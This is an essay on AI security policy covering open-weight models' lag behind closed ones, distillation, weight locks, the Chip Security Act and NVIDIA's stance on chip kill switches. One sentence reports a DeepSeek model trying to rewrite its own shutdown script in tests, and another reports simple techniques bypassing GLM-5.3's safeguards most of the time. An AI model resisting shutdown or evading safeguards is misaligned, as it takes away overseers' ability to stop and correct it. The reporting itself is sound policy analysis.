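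In the April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He also said that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). Both statements could be true if distilled models do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work, but Kratsios gave no figure for the difference.

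A developer can close suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and share warnings with competitors. Uren doubted that the U.S. government's plans would hinder Chinese laboratories much (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model's answers, which is possible only if the developer keeps the model for its own use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

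Estimates of the gap between open and closed models compare their test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Raschka put the lag at about three months. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November.

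The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so someone measuring just before a release will get a longer lag than someone measuring just after it.

The research group Epoch AI combined the results of several cybersecurity tests into one index. As of mid-October 2026, open-weight models were 6-7 months behind on that index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

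Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from the dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after GPT-5.5 passed its score, and Epoch AI published its figure two months later. When both models are compared at release, the lag was about four months in cybersecurity and two months overall.

The remaining difference may not reflect a lasting weakness of open models in cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern when it tested GLM-5.2, released in June. The model's overall ability was similar to that of a model from December 2025, but its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026. Closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in April, which widened the gap in that subject.

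Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap before developers of open models had time to respond to that jump. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a series of simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall on a network through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

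| Source | Open model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months in mid-October |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months at release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months at release |

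The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles new problems. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in using photographs to work out how furniture is assembled, compared with an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. So an overall lag of three months does not mean that open models gain every dangerous skill three months later. AISI cautions that its cybersecurity results are not evidence about other subjects, such as biology.

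These are all measurements of past models, and forecasts have been less reliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line in June and projected that the gap would close completely on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, because the average gap on 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, using a different index from the same company. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but it does not claim to know whether this will continue.

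### How much time a lock buys

If an open model with the same capability arrives after six months, a lock on the original can keep that capability scarce for at most six months. The benefit is smaller still, because the lock makes a difference only if somebody would otherwise have stolen the weights, and only from the time of the theft. If a thief would have succeeded after two months, for example, the lock prevents four months of misuse.

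Suppose that without the lock there is a 5 per cent chance of theft at the end of each month, and that an equivalent open model arrives after T months. The average time during which a thief would have had the capability early is

0.05 × [(T − 1) + 0.95(T − 2) + 0.95²(T − 3) + …]

where the sum stops when the bracketed number of months reaches zero.

| Months until an open equivalent | Average misuse prevented by a perfect lock |
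|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 months, or about 4 days |
| 6 | 0.7 months, or about 3 weeks |
| 12 | 2.8 months, or about 12 weeks |

Doubling the lag makes the lock roughly four times as valuable, because a thief has more time to succeed and longer to use the stolen weights. The theft rate is invented, and a state would presumably try hardest in the first weeks, when the weights are most valuable. The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which a thief who succeeds after one month gets five months' use of a capability that most defenders don't have.

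The published lags somewhat understate how long a lock must protect a model's weights. They start at a closed model's release, but the weights exist before that, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it three months after release, the weights need protection for six months. During the first three months, nobody outside the developer can distil the model, so theft is a larger part of the risk.

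Even if an American company locked its weights perfectly, any competitor could still independently develop and publish a similar model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this argument further in June, when officials were debating who should have access to Anthropic's strongest models. His conclusion was slightly premature because GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched closed models from February at hacking, but not the much stronger Mythos Preview from April. Mythos Preview gave its users a head start, but it lasted only months.

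### Using the delay to repair software

A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw, even one who later gets a better model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which the paper describes as having similarly strong hacking abilities.

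Finding a flaw does not repair it, though. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the time between when a fix is published and when users receive it. In the tests, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to attack six successive versions of the Firefox browser before users had received those fixes. Each attack needed about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates every week, and many organisations are much slower to install them, so the delay a lock provides may end before the fixes arrive.

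In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views on these risks after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October 2026. He cited reports that security teams were under strain, but read the extra work as a sign that the system was responding. The number of newly found flaws may take a long time to level off.

Delay is less useful against biological weapons. A software company can write a repair in days and send it to everyone at once. In 2020, even with enormous funding, companies needed about 11 months from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first authorised vaccines in Western countries, and longer to make enough doses. A six-month head start would be too short to develop and produce a vaccine, and defenders could not prepare one for a pathogen nobody had yet designed.

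### Why nuclear weapons spread more slowly

Stolen nuclear secrets spread the ability to make a bomb much more slowly. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The design saved the Soviet Union some time, but the country did not test its own bomb until August 1949 because it first had to build a reactor and a chemical plant to produce the plutonium. The material for a bomb is scarce, expensive and hard to produce in secret.

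A model's weights are more like a finished weapon than a weapon design. Suppliers can restrict the chips needed to run them, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons keep their value for decades because the weapons spread slowly. Four countries had nuclear weapons when Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962, and nine have them now. A terrorist group that failed to unlock a stolen bomb could not download an equivalent six months later. Someone who stole a locked AI model might be able to, because competitors are trying to reproduce what the lock protects and some intend to give it away.

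### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have large benefits that a lock would remove. Users can run an open model on their own machines without sharing their data with anyone else. They can adapt it to their work, and no company or government can change or withdraw it, as happened to Anthropic's customers under the June export order. Outside researchers can examine the weights, which some kinds of safety research require. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

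Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had made leading American models refuse to help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports this, along with Z.ai's argument that a world with open means of attack also needs "an open shield". Z.ai offered to use one of its models to scan open-source software for flaws, but admitted that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 once it had published the weights.

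AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so independent evidence is useful. AISI met little resistance when it tested earlier open models on hacking tasks. Safeguards inside published weights are also often easy to remove by retraining.

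### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, one of the leading publishers of open weights, has set conditions on releasing its strongest models. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company says it remains committed to open weights. It will test every model it intends to publish without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not come with downloaded weights. About a week earlier, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the company's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

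DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each risk.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety tests |
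| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin of safety |

DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and may invite outside experts. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

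The levels also depend on what other companies do. If DeepSeek holds back a model that is unusually good at hacking, open models may fall further behind in hacking, and locks on closed models will matter more. But L1 covers anything weaker than the best open model already available. If Z.ai published a more dangerous model next month, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one after only the ordinary safety tests.

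## Who accepts locks in AI chips and who refuses

As of 5 December 2026, no American law requires an AI chip to carry a lock. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Congress may pass this month. It would mainly help officials trace chips, but would not stop a smuggled chip from working.

Support for the bill has grown with the evidence of smuggling. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report summarized by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). On 3 December Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and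 national security*).

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a particle physicist, originally wanted an actual lock, telling Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) likewise pairs circuits that prove a chip's location with licences that expire.

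Congress received a narrower bill. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. Republican Bill Huizenga was the House version's lead sponsor, and Foster was co-lead. Later drafts allowed more time and more ways to comply.

| Version | Time allowed after enactment | What advanced chips sent abroad would need |
|---|---|---|
| Foster's plan before introduction | Not stated | Tracking, and a block on starting without a licence |
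| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification |
| Proposed amendment, August 2025 | One year | Location verification, using technology feasible at enactment |
| House committee version, March 2026 | One year | A reliable way to check for diversion, which could be an inspection |

The 180-day deadline comes from a summary by the tracking service LegisTrack, and the August wording comes from an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025). Another draft on the committee's website widens the meaning of "chip security mechanism" to include visits to count the chips and certificates in which an American company confirms that it still controls all of them. Ping-based verification, which times a chip's replies to signals, is another option.

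*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the act's March 2026 version, which leaves the choice among these methods to the Commerce Department. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but rightly points out that the act requires "periodic" inspections but not unannounced ones, so an operator who knew the schedule could hide the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

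The department could therefore carry out the March version without any manufacturer changing a chip. That flexibility may help explain the committee's 42–0 vote, recorded in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), because members who wanted a technical control and members who feared one could both support the text.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so the wording may differ from the March version.

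### Finding a chip or switching it off

If a chip fails a location check, the government learns that somebody may have smuggled it. Officials can then investigate the buyer or refuse the seller's next licence. An off-switch like the one Petrie proposed would stop the chip itself. In nuclear terms, a location check is closer to counting the bombs at an allied base than to fitting them with PALs.

The bill's supporters rely on this distinction. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The fund concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause only prevents the Commerce Department from using the Act to require them, so manufacturers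 could still add them.

A location check also gives less information than some politicians imply. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A check that imprecise might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, but it would easily show that a chip in either place was not in China, nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

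Location checks do not detect when chips are rented remotely. Lawmakers are addressing remote rental in the AI Overwatch Act, another bill Scott approved. The Commerce Department has also issued rules on remote access.

Export-control advocates accept these limits because smuggling often follows a simple pattern. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes smugglers who declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship the chips on to China. Even a rough location would reveal the diversion. GeoComply sells location technology, so it would profit from the requirement. According to Sputnik, it admitted this in a letter to congressional leaders with two other companies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, also expects it to make export controls more effective.

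### What NVIDIA opposed and what it adopted

In August 2025 NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that the company's chips, used in systems including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company called hardware controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the same objection to location verification and warns that allied countries would share the risk.

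The security objection is much stronger against off-switches than against location checks, because a stolen off-switch key could stop computers that people depend on, while a stolen location key would only help hide smuggled chips.

NVIDIA also contrasted hardwired controls with optional software, such as the tools that find or erase a lost phone. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) explains that the owner can turn such software off and the maker can fix its flaws. But a smuggler could also turn the software off.

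The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, argued in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members also feared losing exports. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and is recalling a private conversation, so his account would be weak evidence by itself.

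NVIDIA's later conduct makes it hard for the industry to keep calling location checks infeasible. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, the industry's largest member, announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. The requirement does not show whether the checks would stop a determined smuggler.

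The announcement is consistent with what NVIDIA wrote in 2025, because Fleet Intelligence locates chips without disabling them, but the software is no longer optional for these customers. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It has also not said how many GPUs it has sold in total, so the 100,000 figure is hard to interpret. For comparison, the AI company xAI installed about that many in a single data centre in 2024.

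NVIDIA made the announcement three days before Huang's hearing, where senators from both parties asked about chips reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The company may have hoped to avoid stricter rules. Its public statements show which positions it was willing to defend at each stage, but not how much it thought tracking would cost or how many customers it expected to lose.

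### China's summons over the H20

At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip with reduced performance that the company had designed to meet American limits on exports to China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulators also mentioned American lawmakers' call for chip tracking. NVIDIA published a denial the following week, in English and Chinese.

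Both sides made public statements, but neither published technical evidence. Foster had given the claim about tracking some support by telling Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by the agency agreed. Nobody has publicly shown that NVIDIA could disable an H20 remotely. Still, Foster's first plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, so Chinese officials had a basis for suggesting that a future chip might contain such a control.

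The regulators also had an economic motive, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and doubts about the American product encourage them to do so. Customers could not check for a switch themselves because NVIDIA keeps much of its hardware design and firmware secret, and a company cannot prove to outsiders that a closed design contains no switch.

It is hard to tell whether suspicion of a hidden switch lost NVIDIA any sales. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but American export limits and Chinese industrial policy could explain that on their own. By July 2026 Beijing's complaint was broader. It denounced the plan to add the three export bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

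### Allies and a foreign off-switch

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware and policy, argues that a remote off-switch would deter even American allies from buying chips that have one. Buyers would be spending heavily on computers that another government could stop during a dispute over trade or foreign policy.

American officials have raised the same fear about Chinese goods, warning that China might remotely disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) cites these warnings and doubts that even close allies would accept an American switch in their own computers. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said one aim of a new set of policies was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez (2026),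 in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*).

The size of the effect depends on what else buyers can get. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips and would lose $2 billion if somebody switched them off. If it sees a 2 per cent chance of that over the chips' working life, the expected loss is

0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million

or 4 per cent of the purchase price. The company would still buy the chips unless an alternative without the switch was nearly as good. AMD would be no escape, because it is an American company subject to the same law. An off-switch would therefore lose few sales at first, but it would give allied governments a reason to pay for chips of their own. Governments may also react more strongly than this calculation suggests, because they care about the worst case as well as the average.

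One reply to Heim from defenders of chip controls is to let the buyer hold the key. This removes foreign control of the switch and protects the buyer against theft, but it does not help when the buyer is the smuggler, as in the pattern ASF and GeoComply describe.

Open designs and independent audits address suspicions of hidden controls. If specialists from several countries could inspect the design and the factory, they could check whether a supposed location device also contained a way to stop the chip. But neither measure would reassure a buyer who knew about an off-switch and feared the government would use it.

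Sharing control would address that fear more directly, and Foster's talk included international cooperation on licensing GPUs. But a buyer's government with a veto over shutdowns could protect a favoured company that had broken the rules.

Chavez suggests clear legal rules instead, because Washington cannot credibly promise never to cut off its allies. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) is about the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models, which cut off allied users without any switch in a chip. An ally that buys its own chips to avoid another such order would be especially reluctant to accept a switch in them.

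### Surveillance and concentrated power

NVIDIA compared hardware controls to the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a key that could decrypt the calls, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Civil-liberties groups objected to building surveillance into private equipment, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users block the government's access. The US Justice Department was the only significant buyer of the telephones, and the scheme had ended by 1996.

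The comparison with Clipper fits an off-switch better than a location check. Clipper would have given the government access to what people said, whereas a location check reveals roughly where a machine is, though operators might reasonably worry about what else the tracking software reports. Splitting the Clipper key between two agencies did little to win public trust because both belonged to the same government. An AI chip licensed by several American agencies would have the same problem abroad.

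In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman objects more to concentrated power than to surveillance. He argues that if American officials could both track and disable the world's most valuable chips, other countries would have handed the United States enormous power. He compares this with the rumoured kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly.

Users of open-weight models have a related reason to object to licensed chips, because they would need the licensing authority's permission to keep using the hardware. Location checks do not create this dependence if a failed check leads to an investigation but does not stop the chip from running.

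### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The US government has also tried to control who may receive a model's weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

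The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the minimum training time would be

10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days. Real training uses perhaps 40 per cent of the chips' full speed, so it would take about a month. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 close allies were largely exempt. So were open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign user could download something better.

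Companies were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. So foreign buyers' resentment was part of the official case for withdrawing the control, although the administration also opposed it as a regulation.

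Even if the rule had survived, it would not have locked any weights, because a licence requirement restricts where law-abiding companies may send a file but does not stop a thief from taking it.

### Who gains what commanders gained

Kennedy could order PALs because his government owned the weapons and paid for the locks, and commanders got permission to disperse the weapons in return. Private companies and foreign governments own most AI chips. The manufacturer has to build the control and the buyer has to accept it, while the US government gets the main benefit, which is less smuggling.

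The nearest equivalent to dispersal would be permission to sell chips in places that American officials now distrust. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that well-designed chip controls could allow narrower export restrictions, which would give foreign buyers less reason to abandon American suppliers. GeoComply and its partners told Congress that reliable verification would bring faster approvals, new markets and larger contracts. According to LegisTrack, the Chip Security Act as introduced also called for a plan covering further protections and more flexible export controls. It did not promise licences for tracked chips.

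The legislation offers no such exchange for sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, whether or not the chips can be tracked. A cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore has more to gain from tracking, because it is suspected of being a route for chips to China and could use location records to show that its chips are still on site. NVIDIA would also gain if those records kept the region open to its sales.

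People accept hardware controls when they get something in return. CNAS notes that Apple's phones block unauthorised applications and that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its own data centres are still sound. Google controls both the chips and the checks. An iPhone buyer gives Apple some control in exchange for a safer phone, and can buy another brand.

AI developers could gain the most from locks on weights. A developer that can restrict a key to sealed, approved chips can place its model in more data centres, including ones it does not own, much as PALs let commanders move bombs to more bases. The developer chooses the lock and holds the key, so it has the same interest as Kennedy's government in making the lock work. It has no comparable reason to welcome a licence that lets someone else stop its chips.
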